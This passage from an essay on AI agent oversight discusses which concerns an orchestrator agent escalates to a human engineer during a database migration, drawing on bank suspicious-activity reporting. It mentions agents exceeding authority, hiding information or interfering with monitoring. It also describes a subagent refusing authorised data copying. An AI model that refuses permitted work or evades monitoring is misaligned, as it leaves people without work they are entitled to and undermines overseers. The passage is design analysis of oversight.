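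American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks filed about 163,000 in 2000, though the 2023 figure also covers other kinds of business. Growth alone doesn't prove that the extra reports are useless. But the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their 2017 reports. The share that proved useful is probably higher, because the banks have an interest in a low number and investigators may search the reports without contacting the bank.

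Orchestrators will have the same incentive to over-report as the banks if their developers penalise a missed concern heavily and a needless one hardly at all. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. A developer can do the equivalent by counting needless escalations against the orchestrator in training, even those it sends under a mandatory rule. The company could also require the subagent to name the record, the step and the possible loss before a concern qualifies, and this extra work would serve the same purpose as the fee.

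A long list of mandatory concerns can make the engineer miss real problems, even if reading the messages takes her no time. On the earlier assumptions about her attention, ten needless mandatory messages a night would make her miss about one more real problem every nine nights. The list would be worth having only if it caught more problems than that.

After these tests, five of the original seven criteria remain, in a narrower form:

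- Somebody's life or safety may be in danger.
- A step that nobody can undo may cause a loss above the limit the accountable human has set.
- The work would involve a risk that nobody authorised the orchestrator to accept, including a serious risk to outsiders.
- A specific record suggests that a crime is under way, or that an intruder controls a system or an agent.
- An agent, including the orchestrator, may have exceeded its authority, misstated an approval, hidden information or interfered with monitoring.

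These concerns should also arrive through a separate channel, which can have its own ringtone. If they come in the same feed as the questions about phone formats, the engineer will read them with the same attention. An alert stands out more on a channel that is silent most nights. A single concern on the list is enough to trigger an alert, whereas Claude Code's fallback is triggered only after several blocked actions.

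Once a year, someone should review every concern the list sent to a human and count how often it changed what that person did. Those counts alone can't settle which categories to remove, because real disasters are rare. Twelve false alarms about danger to life are still compatible with one such warning in five being real. The reviewer should look for false alarms with a common cause and narrow the trigger. If nine of the twelve came from old complaints that staff had already answered, the rule can exempt those. When an accident happens without a warning reaching a human, the reviewer should first check whether an existing category covered it. If one did, the orchestrator failed to apply the list, and making the list longer won't help. Regulated industries also debate which reports to require. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, asked the regulator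 to stop requiring immediate reports of non-emergency events, arguing that plants already tell the inspectors stationed on site.

### The phone numbers, the addresses and the backup

The orchestrator settled the question about phone formats an hour before the duplicate arrived, and it doesn't need to tell anyone about it if the format it chose keeps the country codes. It needs to check this, because if the format drops them, deleting the old database will destroy them permanently, and for a company with many customers abroad the loss could exceed the limit.

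The engineer's instructions authorize the copying of names, addresses and dates of birth, although the subagent's refusal looks more serious because it involves outsiders and raises a question of authority. If the subagent still refuses after reading the instructions and has nothing to add, the orchestrator can reassign the copying, pass on the objection with it, and put a line in the morning report. If the subagent replies that outside contractors can read the new system, the orchestrator must tell the engineer before the copying starts, because she may not have known about that risk when she listed the table.

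The backup warning is on the list for two reasons. The loss would be irreversible and above any plausible limit, and the orchestrator has no authority to accept the risk. The orchestrator's estimate that the backup is probably fine doesn't change this. The engineer gets a call at four unless a trial restore succeeds first.
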